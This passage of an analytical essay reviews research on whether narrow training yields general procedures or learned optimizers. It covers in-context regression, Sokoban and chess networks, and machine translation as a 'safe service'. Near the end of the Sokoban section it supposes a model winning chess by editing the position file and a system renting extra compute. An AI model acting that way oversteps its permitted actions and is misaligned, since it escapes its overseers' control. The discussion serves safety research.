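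Suppose there is one input and the network has stored two slopes, 1 and 3. The first example has x = 1 and y = 2.2. Slope 1 misses by 1.2 and slope 3 by 0.8, so the squared errors are 1.44 and 0.64. Dividing by 2σ², which is 0.5, gives 2.88 and 1.28. Since exp(−2.88) is 0.056 and exp(−1.28) is 0.278, slope 3 gets 83% of the weight and slope 1 gets 17%, so the estimated slope is about 2.66. Ridge regression gives 2.2 / 1.25, or 1.76.

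After one example, both estimates are wrong by about the same amount. They separate if more examples arrive with x = 1 and y = 2.2:

| Examples seen | Average of remembered slopes | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.10 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.17 |

As evidence accumulates, the average converges to 3, the nearer of its two candidate slopes, while ridge regression approaches 2.2.

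If the true slope is one of the remembered ones, memory does much better than ridge regression. After a single example with x = 1 and y = 3, the average is 2.999, while ridge regression gives 2.4. The loss counts early predictions as much as late ones, so a network that remembers its training rules can always get a lower training loss than one that uses ridge regression. If only the loss mattered, training should therefore produce memorization at every M.

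### How many rules it takes

The network matched the weighted average only when M, the number of training rules, was small. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences regardless of M. With up to about 2⁶ (64) rules, its errors closely matched those of the weighted average, so it did as well as possible on the training rules and poorly on new ones. With more rules, it began to do better than the weighted average on new rules and worse on the training rules. With enough rules, its predictions were close to those of ridge regression on both.

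That change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues looked for a sharper boundary by training on two and four times as many sequences without adding any rules. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules, the extra training improved the network's memory of the rules and moved it away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression. The researchers called the point between these two numbers the *task-diversity threshold*.

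The network may still have been memorizing its training rules but been unable to store so many accurately. To test this, the researchers replaced each training rule in the weighted average with a small cloud of similar rules, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new rules. The network still did better than this modified average. They also tested rules halfway between two training rules. With 2¹⁰ (1,024) rules in training, the network beat the weighted average on these but did not match ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) rules, it matched ridge regression.

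The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of slopes per rule doubled, from about 2¹⁴ with 8 slopes to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of possible rules grows much faster. If each slope could only be plus or minus one, there would be 256 rules with 8 slopes and more than four billion with 32. A network therefore does not need to be trained on most of the possible rules before it can handle new ones.

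But the threshold also depended on the network and how it was trained. For a smaller network with four layers, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules. Making this network wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a bigger network can store more. Widening the main network made no difference. Using more *weight decay*, a training penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the network's predictions worse.

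If a developer wants a network to stay with the cases it trained on, 10,000 rules would be few enough for the main network but too many for the small one. To predict which procedure a network will use, the developer needs to know the network and the training method as well as the number of training tasks.

### Why training settles for a worse score

In 2023 it was unclear why training would not arrive at the solution with the lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explained this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing the rules gives a lower loss but is more complex, because the network has to store them. With eight slopes per rule, 64 rules take 512 numbers and 32,768 rules take 262,144. The formula for ridge regression is the same length however many rules there are.

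They assumed that networks favour simple solutions at first and that evidence from training gradually outweighs this preference. In their model, the network's prediction is a mixture of the memorizing prediction and the general one, and the following quantity sets the proportions:

log-odds of memorizing = γT^(1−α) × ΔL − C

T is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorizing. C is the extra complexity of memorizing, estimated by running file-compression programs on the code and data for each method and taking the smallest result. At zero, the two methods have equal weight. The model's three adjustable numbers are γ, α and a power inside C that sets how heavily complexity counts.

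For illustration, let γ be 1, α be 0.5 and ΔL be 0.1, and let C equal the number of rules, M. Memorizing takes over when 0.1 × √T reaches M, which is when T = 100M². That takes 10,000 steps with 10 rules and a million with 100, so ten times as many rules need a hundred times as much training. In practice the training needed would grow even faster, because more rules fill the gaps between the old ones, which makes the two methods' predictions more similar and shrinks ΔL.

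The model therefore predicts that a network trained on a moderate number of rules will first learn the general method and later lose it. Experiments matched this prediction on three problems: regression, guessing the mix of balls in an urn, and classifying items. Networks trained on a moderate number of tasks used the general method at first, then went back to memorizing as training continued. Raventós and colleagues had already seen this in their small network when it trained on fewer rules than its threshold. The network's predictions approached ridge regression and then moved away, and doubling the number of rules delayed the turning point by a factor of about 1.4.

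With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions, including in training runs that the researchers had not used to set those numbers. Wider networks memorized more, and the model reproduced this with a smaller penalty for complexity. However, it has been fitted only to the rules used in training, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed file size is a crude measure of what is complex for a transformer. Two other teams, one of them working on the same regression problem, had already found a similar tradeoff between loss and complexity using different approaches.

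### Whether memorizing always returns

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more training above it brought the network closer to ridge regression, and that training the small network four times as long did not move the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that even with many tasks a network slowly drifts back towards memorizing. Their formula also implies this, since T keeps growing and C does not.

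Their evidence for the drift comes from the urn problem, so it does not refute a result about regression. They also accept that when there are so many tasks that both methods give nearly the same predictions, memorizing could take practically forever to return. The question for regression is whether memorizing returns very slowly or never.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a related problem, where both sides are partly right. Its networks read sequences from *Markov chains*, processes that jump between a fixed set of states (here ten), with the probability of each jump depending only on the current state. Each chain has its own table of probabilities, and the network must predict the next state. It can identify the chain and recall its table, or it can estimate the probabilities from the jumps it has just seen, which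 works on any chain.

They found two thresholds. The first, at about 94 chains, depended on which of two parts of the network formed first. The part that estimates chances from the sequence took about the same time to form however many chains there were, while memorizing took longer with more chains. Near this threshold, 64 networks trained on the same chains from different random starting weights gave different results. Some learned the general method early, and others never did.

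They used two interventions to test whether it was a race. Slowing down the general part roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which makes memorizing much easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention did not change the network's design, so its effect on the threshold must come from the speed of learning.

Their second threshold was at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, networks learned the general method first and memorized later, as Wurgaft and colleagues would predict. The delay before memorizing grew steeply as the number of chains approached 7,000, roughly as one over the square of the distance to 7,000, so it was about 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues think networks never switch to memorizing, because they have no room to store so many tables and find the right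 one.

The "never" is extrapolated, not observed directly. A fitted curve goes to infinity at 7,000, and a second method, which extrapolates the share of chains that the network memorizes, gives about 5,000. The limit should also depend on the size of the network. Removing one layer from a simplified version of the memorizing part reduced the limit tenfold. Still, a network of fixed size cannot store an unlimited number of tables, so some upper limit is very likely, and regression probably has one too.

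Mathematical work on simpler models gives broadly similar results. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), when there are few training tasks, error on new tasks rises during training even as training error falls. When there are many, both errors fall. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports an experiment with 1.2 million training sequences divided among 24 to 192 tasks. Having more tasks narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and new ones. For one of the two kinds of learner tested, this was partly because the learner got worse at the training tasks.

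These findings show that a network can be more general halfway through training than at the end, which matters for safety arguments that depend on keeping training narrow. A developer who checks only the finished network could miss an ability that an earlier saved copy has. Stopping training early to save money could also leave the developer with the more general version.

### Counting rules and covering directions

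M is the number of rules, but a thousand nearly identical rules add much less variety than a thousand different ones. Suppose that the slopes in training average 1 with a variance of 0.0001, so that nearly all lie between 0.98 and 1.02. If the network then sees examples from a rule with a slope of 2.2, the best estimate given the training slopes is 1.0005 after one example and about 1.008 after 16. Both methods would give roughly this answer. Even a network that estimated slopes perfectly for its training rules would be far off here, because it would attribute the difference between 2.2 and 1 to noise.

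Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, worked out how far a network can go beyond its training rules. Suppose the rules have four inputs, and half of the training rules use only the first input while the other half use only the second. They proved that a simple single-layer transformer will still learn to handle rules that combine the first two inputs in any proportion, given enough examples.

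Rules that use the third and fourth inputs are a different matter. The error on new rules is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of independent directions that the training rules covered, in this case two, and θ is the angle between the new rules and those directions. With a noise variance of 0.25, the error is 0.25 for rules that use only the first two inputs, which is just the noise. It is 0.75 at an angle of 30 degrees. For rules that use only the third and fourth inputs, the angle is 90 degrees and the error is 2.25, the same as from predicting zero every time. The network has learned to ignore those inputs because they never mattered in training.

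More examples do not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited number. Experiments with a six-layer transformer showed the same pattern. Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of in-context learning. That claim goes further than their evidence, which is a proof for one very simple network and experiments on a small one. Their result does explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers can handle unfamiliar tasks, since new rules that look unfamiliar can still be combinations of the old ones.

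Training on a mix of task types also helps a network learn faster. If two groups of rules share some inputs, the network learns to use those inputs first, because they matter in both groups, and then learns the rest quickly. When researchers mixed linear functions with other types of function, the long plateau in the loss at the start of training became shorter.

Older research defined variety as coverage from the start. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, considered tasks that all rely on the same few features of the input but combine them differently. A learner first works out the features from many training tasks, then only has to learn how to combine them for a new task. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the training tasks diverse if any set of features that works well on those tasks on average must also work well on the hardest new task, allowing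 for a factor ν. When ν is small, good performance in training guarantees little about performance on new tasks.

When each task is a weighted sum of the features, ν depends on how much the training tasks vary in the direction in which they vary least. With eight features, eight training tasks that each use a different feature, with a weight of 1, give a ν of 0.125. A thousand near-copies give a ν of only about 0.0001 if they all put a weight of 1 on the first feature and random weights of about 0.01 on the other seven.

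For yes-or-no predictions, the part of their limit on the error that comes from learning the features is divided by ν. With the same number of examples per task, that part is more than a hundred times larger for the thousand near-copies than for the eight different tasks, even after allowing for the near-copies' extra data. The limit describes the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller, but the comparison shows why the number of tasks can be completely misleading.

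*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) showed that when the training tasks cover the features, a learner can find those features by pooling examples from every task. The error on a new task is roughly dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂, where d is the number of inputs, k the number of features, T the number of training tasks with n₁ examples each, and n₂ the number of examples of the new task. With 100 inputs, five features, a million pooled examples and 50 new ones, the two terms are 0.0005 and 0.1, so almost all the error comes from learning how to combine the five features.

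Eight random rules with eight slopes each almost certainly cover every direction, but that would not have been enough for Raventós and colleagues, whose network was still memorizing when it was trained on 64. In the 2020 work, people decide in advance that the learner will find shared features and then fit each new task by further training. An in-context learner has to discover its own procedure for learning new rules. Training on many rules makes that discovery more likely, while coverage limits which rules the procedure works on. Kwon and colleagues could study coverage separately because they gave their networks an unlimited supply of rules.

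### When one procedure would be enough

Linear regression, like sorting, requires an unlimited number of mappings, one for every possible rule, but only one algorithm, since ridge regression handles them all. However, a network may not learn this algorithm. In the experiments, a network trained on 64 rules learned to remember them, even though ridge regression would have worked nearly as well on those rules once there were enough examples, and far better on all others.

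The column method taught in school adds any two whole numbers, but a network could get every two-digit sum right without it. There are only 8,100 ways to pair two-digit numbers, so the network might store all the answers, or it might combine rules of thumb. For 47 + 38, one rule could be that numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5, and another that the sum is somewhere in the eighties. Only 85 fits both. A perfect score on two-digit sums would not distinguish these methods from the column method, but a test on ten-digit numbers probably would.

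Networks can generalise through more than one mechanism. In the networks that Gibson and colleagues studied, the general method usually worked by finding earlier appearances of the current state and noting which states came next. They also built a simplified network that could not look back in this way. It condensed the whole sequence into a list of numbers and predicted from that. With enough chains in training and a long enough list, it did just as well on new chains.

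The kind of general procedure a network learns also matters for the worry about learned optimizers. Ridge regression calculates its answer directly, while the weighted average over remembered rules is closer to an internal search because it scores every stored candidate against the examples. In this problem, more variety led networks away from the weighted average and toward ridge regression. This is some evidence against assuming that a more general procedure must involve more search, although it is only one problem, and its direct solution is unusually simple.

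This conclusion also concerns only a network's predictions, which do not show how it computes them. Other researchers have worked out weights that would make a transformer solve regression by improving a guess step by step inside the network, much as training improves weights. Raventós and colleagues noted that finding out whether trained networks do this would take more experiments.

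## Chess, Sokoban and mazes

In the regression experiments, a network could calculate the answer with a formula. Nobody has such a formula for chess, so computers usually play it by searching through possible moves and replies and comparing where they lead. Games are therefore a better test of whether narrow training can produce a learned optimizer. They are narrow in input (a board), output (a move) and objective (how the game ends), but they have so many positions that a network constantly gets new ones.

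In 2019, the strongest programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a trained network with a search procedure that people had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought such games might require search, so an ordinary network trained to play chess well without the written procedure would plausibly have to learn something like a search of its own. That would make it a learned optimizer. They assumed reasonable limits on computation, since unlimited training could presumably prepare a network for almost any position. They chose not to run an experiment, partly because it was hard to tell from a network's weights whether it was searching. Researchers have since looked inside networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

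### Learning Sokoban without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network plays, earns points for good results, and training makes the moves that led to those points more likely. The networks had no planning procedure and no copy of the rules for trying out moves. They were *recurrent*, meaning they kept a memory from one step to the next. The main version ran its three layers three times before each move. The networks trained on 900,000 levels, each 10×10 squares with four boxes.

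After a billion steps of play, this version solved 99% of new levels. Three networks with some form of planning built into their design solved between 56% and 84%.

A high score does not prove that a network plans, so Guez and colleagues also looked for behaviour that planning should produce, such as doing better with more time to compute. When they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network that only recalled a stored response would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. On levels with seven boxes, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller network with one layer and one pass per move.

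The number of training levels also mattered. With 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller network did 33.5 points worse. In the regression results, by contrast, bigger networks memorized more. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues think this is because a large set includes enough easier levels for a network to work its way up to the hard ones. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues doesn't account for the fact that, without this variety, a network may not learn the task at all.

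### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from the numbers inside a network. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's movements. Both predicted far better from the network's internal numbers than from the board alone, so the network had done most of the computation needed to find the route. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed paths from boxes to targets.

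The researchers then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. Inside the network, they added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and a pattern pointing the player towards the long one. The network took the long route and still solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer they edited. A similar edit to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time. Random edits of about the same size worked at most a third of the time. During training, the network began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point when these plans became readable.

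Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90% of the network's box movements 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it lost a tenth of a point with every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network was never rewarded for delaying, but it learned to do so in training because the extra computation gained it more points than the circling lost.

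### Whether the network searches

A network can have a plan without searching for it. Taufeeque and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that the Sokoban network did not search. They found no record inside it of how good each plan was, and the levels on which it needed more thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search program examines more positions. The network might have been improving a single plan by rules of thumb.

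A year later, four of the same researchers traced the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores, for each square, numbers that represent pushing a box from there in each direction. It uses them to build a route:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. On each pass, it extends the routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
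3. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative number, which spreads back along the route and erases it.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, the one with the larger numbers suppresses the other.

Clearing the network's memory of these routes at each step reduced the share of levels it solved by 58%, while clearing the parts of its memory that did not store routes reduced that share by 11%.

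Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that learned optimizers that act in an environment do exist. The case is good but not conclusive. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires a search through possibilities and an objective represented inside the system. The network keeps two routes side by side until one wins, which looks like a search and is evidence the 2024 study did not have. The objective is harder to find. The researchers argue that the numbers along a route act as an estimate of its value, but those numbers do not reflect the route's length, even though training penalized every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. A sceptic could say that the network takes whichever route connects first, without evaluating any of them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves noted that "optimizer" has no general and precise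 definition, so this disagreement may not have an answer.

If the network is an optimizer, its objective differs slightly from the developer's. Training rewarded finishing in few steps, but the network tends to take whichever route connects first. The researchers used this difference to make it take the longer of two routes. This is a harmless example of the mismatch described in the story of the red doors.

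Hubinger and colleagues had also predicted that memory would favour learned search, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to compute. The Sokoban networks fit this prediction. It is less clear whether networks without memory learn to search. Bush and colleagues reported evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network, but Taufeeque and colleagues could reproduce only one of their main findings in such a network.

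### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that reads a board and proposes a move in a single pass. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

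To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller Leela network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, it should contain useful information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

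They tested this in three ways. First, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its numbers for one square into the run on the real board. When that square was the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example), the average effect in the tenth layer was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying even the most influential unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%.

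They then looked for the connection that carries this information to the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or lower. A probe trained on the network's internal numbers predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same type of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

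This is good evidence of look-ahead in hard positions, but it does not establish search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Their puzzles also contained unusually many sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the first piece on the square it moved to, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

Later work supports both sides of the debate. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, which brings it closer to search. But this behavior varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails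 there or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead, so a network can contain a look-ahead procedure and still choose its move in another way.

### Grandmaster play from an engine's judgements

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a different way to get strong play without search. Researchers at Google DeepMind took 530 million positions from ten million Lichess games and used Stockfish, a chess program that relies on search, to score every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion scores and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these scores. The network plays the legal move it scores highest, and it reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans.

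Other researchers improved the method by training with a different loss. *Stop Regressing*, also from 2024, compares such networks with AlphaZero, the program on which Leela is based, on 10,000 puzzles. It reports that the original network beat AlphaZero without search, and that the network trained with the new loss closed the gap to AlphaZero using 400 search simulations.

These networks cannot be simple lists of answers, because there were about 56 training scores for each weight and the largest networks did well on new boards. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the DeepMind network may have learned to look ahead, because it resembles Leela's in design and strength, but they did not examine it. It could also have learned a very large number of general rules about which moves tend to be good.

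Neither chess network is quite the test that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because they were imagining a network that learns from its own play, as the Sokoban networks did. The DeepMind network learned to copy Stockfish's scores, and the Leela network trained on searches by an earlier version of Leela. In both cases, much of the search happened before training, and the network only had to learn the results.

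According to *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), transformers can approximate Stockfish's search remarkably well but still cannot copy it perfectly. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela program, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings. But networks without search have kept improving. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from a single pass. The network also won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but this is weak evidence of grandmaster strength because such a player is well below that level.

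### Search or stored rules

These results may mean that a network can learn to search even in a closed domain. The best support comes from Sokoban, where the network had no planner to copy and researchers could both read and change its plans. The chess results show that a network trained to choose good moves in a single pass can use part of that pass to process future moves.

The other reading is that most of the playing strength comes from stored rules. Jenner and colleagues discarded more than 97% of their puzzles, mainly because a weaker network could already solve them. Those puzzles might not have needed any look-ahead. Some good chess judgements are also hard to reach by looking ahead. A *fortress* is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, and a program that searches move by move may keep rating the stronger side as ahead even though that side can't make progress.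 *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example where its network correctly evaluates a fortress as a draw and finds the only move that holds it.

Methods other than search can also be general, as ridge regression showed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) attributes the transformers' success on unfamiliar boards to compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. A network might learn how a pinned piece behaves and how a knight attacks, then combine the two in a position unlike any in training.

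Both readings are probably right about different positions. Learned search in even a few hard positions is a problem for a safety argument that needs to rule it out in narrow tasks. Judging how powerful the search becomes requires knowing how often it decides the move, which no study here measures over ordinary games.

### Mazes

The Sokoban results are also relevant to the argument that training on a single maze could produce a program that solves every maze, although nobody in these studies trained a network on a single maze. Guez and colleagues came closest with a navigation task on 32×32 grids full of obstacles, but each grid had a new layout. After ten million steps, their recurrent network solved 99% of the grids, compared with 97% for a network with built-in planning and 90% for an ordinary network. These scores do not show how the networks found their paths.

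Long corridors are a more informative test. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the Sokoban network to larger boards in 2024 and tested it on zigzag levels. It solved every level up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however much computing time it had. A search program would not have this limit. The limit was not fundamental, because in the 2025 study the network solved a 40×40 level after the weights that extend routes were multiplied by 1.4. A learned path-finder may therefore use a method that works on any maze, but only over the distances its training required, so testing it on larger mazes could make it look less general than it is.

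### Counting chess three ways

Hubinger and colleagues expected search in chess because of its variety, so it should be possible to say how many instances, N, it has. There are at least three ways to count:

- Chess is one game with one set of rules, so N is 1.
- White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 ways to open and N is 400.
- Every position is a separate problem. The researchers behind *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* extracted 4,204,025 different positions from 34,291 games between computers. The number of possible positions is far larger.

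Suppose that a unit of training effort buys search at the same invented price as before, with f(x) = x², and that there are a million units to spend. The model then gives three different predictions:

| What counts as an instance | N | Search learned, x | Share of training spent on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole game | 1 | 0.5 | Almost none |
| Each way to open | 400 | 200 | 4% |
| Each position in the sample | 4,204,025 | 1,000 | All of it |

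None of these counts fits the model's requirement that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. Counting the whole game as one instance ignores how much positions differ. Counting openings separates games that may later reach similar or identical positions. Counting positions treats two boards that differ by one irrelevant pawn as unrelated problems. The networks reuse what they learn. Jenner and colleagues found 78 components in Leela that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and these help in any position that contains the piece.

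The Leela network seems to contain both look-ahead and stored rules, so the middle row seems to fit it best. This is not evidence that N is 400, because with these numbers any N from a few dozen to almost 2,000 gives a mixture. A developer would have to examine the trained network to estimate N, so the estimate would come too late to predict what training will produce.

### Search that stays on the board

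A network that has learned to search on a board is much less worrying than a system that pursues goals in the world. The Sokoban network's plans consist of squares and four directions. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the people who might switch it off, and its only actions are moves, so even a thousandfold improvement in its search would only make it better at pushing boxes.

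Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about learned optimizers whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world". The Sokoban network's procedure did not extend even to a 40×40 warehouse until researchers changed the network's weights. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

When the network walked in circles, it took a penalty for the extra moves to gain computation that helped it reach its goal. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. Walking in circles was the only way to gain computation on the board, but a system with the same tendency and access to a cloud computing account could rent more machines.

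This could become dangerous even if the objective stayed the same. Suppose a model trained on much of the public web has to win one game of chess and can run commands on the computer that stores the position. It could win by playing well or by editing the file that holds the position. The objective still ends with the game, but the model has learned what files are and can change this one.

Sokoban is strong evidence against one reason for thinking narrow tasks are safe, that they do not produce learned optimizers. Another reason still holds, which is that a learned optimizer can do little harm if it knows only a closed game and can only make moves in it. This protection comes from limits on knowledge and actions, as in Drexler's 2015 proposal, and does not depend on whether the network searches.

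## Machine translation

The Sokoban network can do little harm because it contains no information about anything outside its warehouse. A translation system lacks this protection because translating well requires broad knowledge of the world. Yet translation is Drexler's main example of a safe service. He considers it safe because the task is limited, so his argument depends on what limits the task.

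### What a translator has to handle

Machine translation has a very wide input domain. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year, and its 2025 test texts included newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, an amateur writer's story, Japanese fiction from 1938 and 1942, school exercises and automatic transcripts of YouTube videos (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

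The output is one text in a language the user chooses. The objective is narrow because the job ends when the system returns that text.

Translation, like sorting, requires an unlimited number of mappings from inputs to outputs, because every new text needs its own translation. But a few lines of code can sort any list, while a translation program needs at least the vocabulary and grammar of two languages. An old example shows that it also needs a lot of knowledge that is not about language.

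### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wanted to show that computers could not, without human help, translate as well as a qualified person. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, so a translator into French has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. Grammar does not help, since both senses are nouns that can follow "in the". Nearby words help a little, because "toy" suggests a child, but a program that relies on them can easily go wrong. Bar-Hillel points out that a method that correctly identifies "pen" as a writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand" would do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen",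 where the word must mean an enclosure.

Size settles the question. A toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and an object has to be smaller than its container. None of this is in the story, and a dictionary would not normally include it.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine such knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, because anyone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. They work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

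Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress would look better than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting only the choice of words. If a program settled sixteen words and left three options for each of the other four, 81 versions would remain. If there were 40,000 versions at first, the program would have eliminated 99.8% of them. But choosing one version from 40,000 takes about 15.3 bits of information, and the program would have supplied only about nine. He expected the remaining part to take many times the effort of the first.

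He was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but his forecast has proved less accurate. Networks now learn a great deal of that knowledge from their training text. In the 2025 comparison, professional human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that people evaluated. Several agencies supplied the human translations, and their quality may have varied, so this doesn't mean that machines have overtaken good translators in the other nine pairs.

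### Drexler's translator

Drexler accepted that a translator needs broad knowledge and argued that this does not make it dangerous. In his EA Global talk, he described a translator as a mathematical function "of type character string to character string". It takes in text, returns text, and starts again with the next text. He wanted this function to know everything about the world and about people, because its translations would then be better, but he did not consider it an agent.

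Withholding knowledge, as Drexler proposed in 2015, is not an option for machine translation, because the knowledge a translator needs has no clear boundary. Translating a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, and a history of chemistry requires knowledge of both chemistry and history. In the 2019 report, he argues instead that training focused on the task is what limits a translator.

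In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that a superintelligent Google Translate might handle multilingual puns easily but would still be a translation app.

### Why "string to string" is not enough

Drexler describes the input and output types of machine translation correctly, but a general chat assistant has the same types. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests language models on translation, linguistic reasoning, open-ended writing, summarizing across languages and judging other models' answers. A model can do all five by reading and writing text.

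A function that only returns a string can't send an email or rent a computer, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. These limits are a real protection, but a chat assistant without tools or memory has them too. The function's type also doesn't restrict what the string contains, which could be a translation, a threat or a program that somebody then runs.

Suppose a user pastes in "Could you send me the invoice by Friday?" and chooses French. A translator should return the same question in French. A chat assistant that receives only the question might ask which invoice the user means, or draft one. Both tasks start from the same text and produce text, but they differ in which outputs count as good.

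| Measure | Translator | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Wide: any text | Wide: any text |
| Output format | One text in a chosen language | One text |
| Objective scope | Ends with the translation | Ends with the reply, or extends over a whole conversation if developers train for that |
| Required mappings | Unlimited: one for each text | Unlimited: one for each request, including requests to translate |
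| Required algorithms | Unknown, but the program must hold a lot of knowledge | Unknown, but the program must hold at least as much |

In the same report, Drexler gives a better account of what makes translation narrow. He observes that nobody who builds a translator writes down a formal definition of translating. The training data, the scoring and the limits on resources define the task implicitly. In a set of paired sentences, every English question comes with the same question in French, so a network learns to translate questions and not to answer them. Trained on other data, a network with the same types of input and output would learn to answer them.

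On this account, a translator stays within its task only as far as it was trained to, so the limit is less certain to hold for inputs that differ from the training data. The type description made the limit look like a mathematical property, which would hold for every input.

### One task or twelve

A system that translates many languages may be performing one task or several. In 2016, researchers at Google trained a single network to translate between 12 language pairs. According to Drexler, it had 278 million weights, no more than Google's model for one pair, and its quality was "reasonably close" to that of the best single-pair models.

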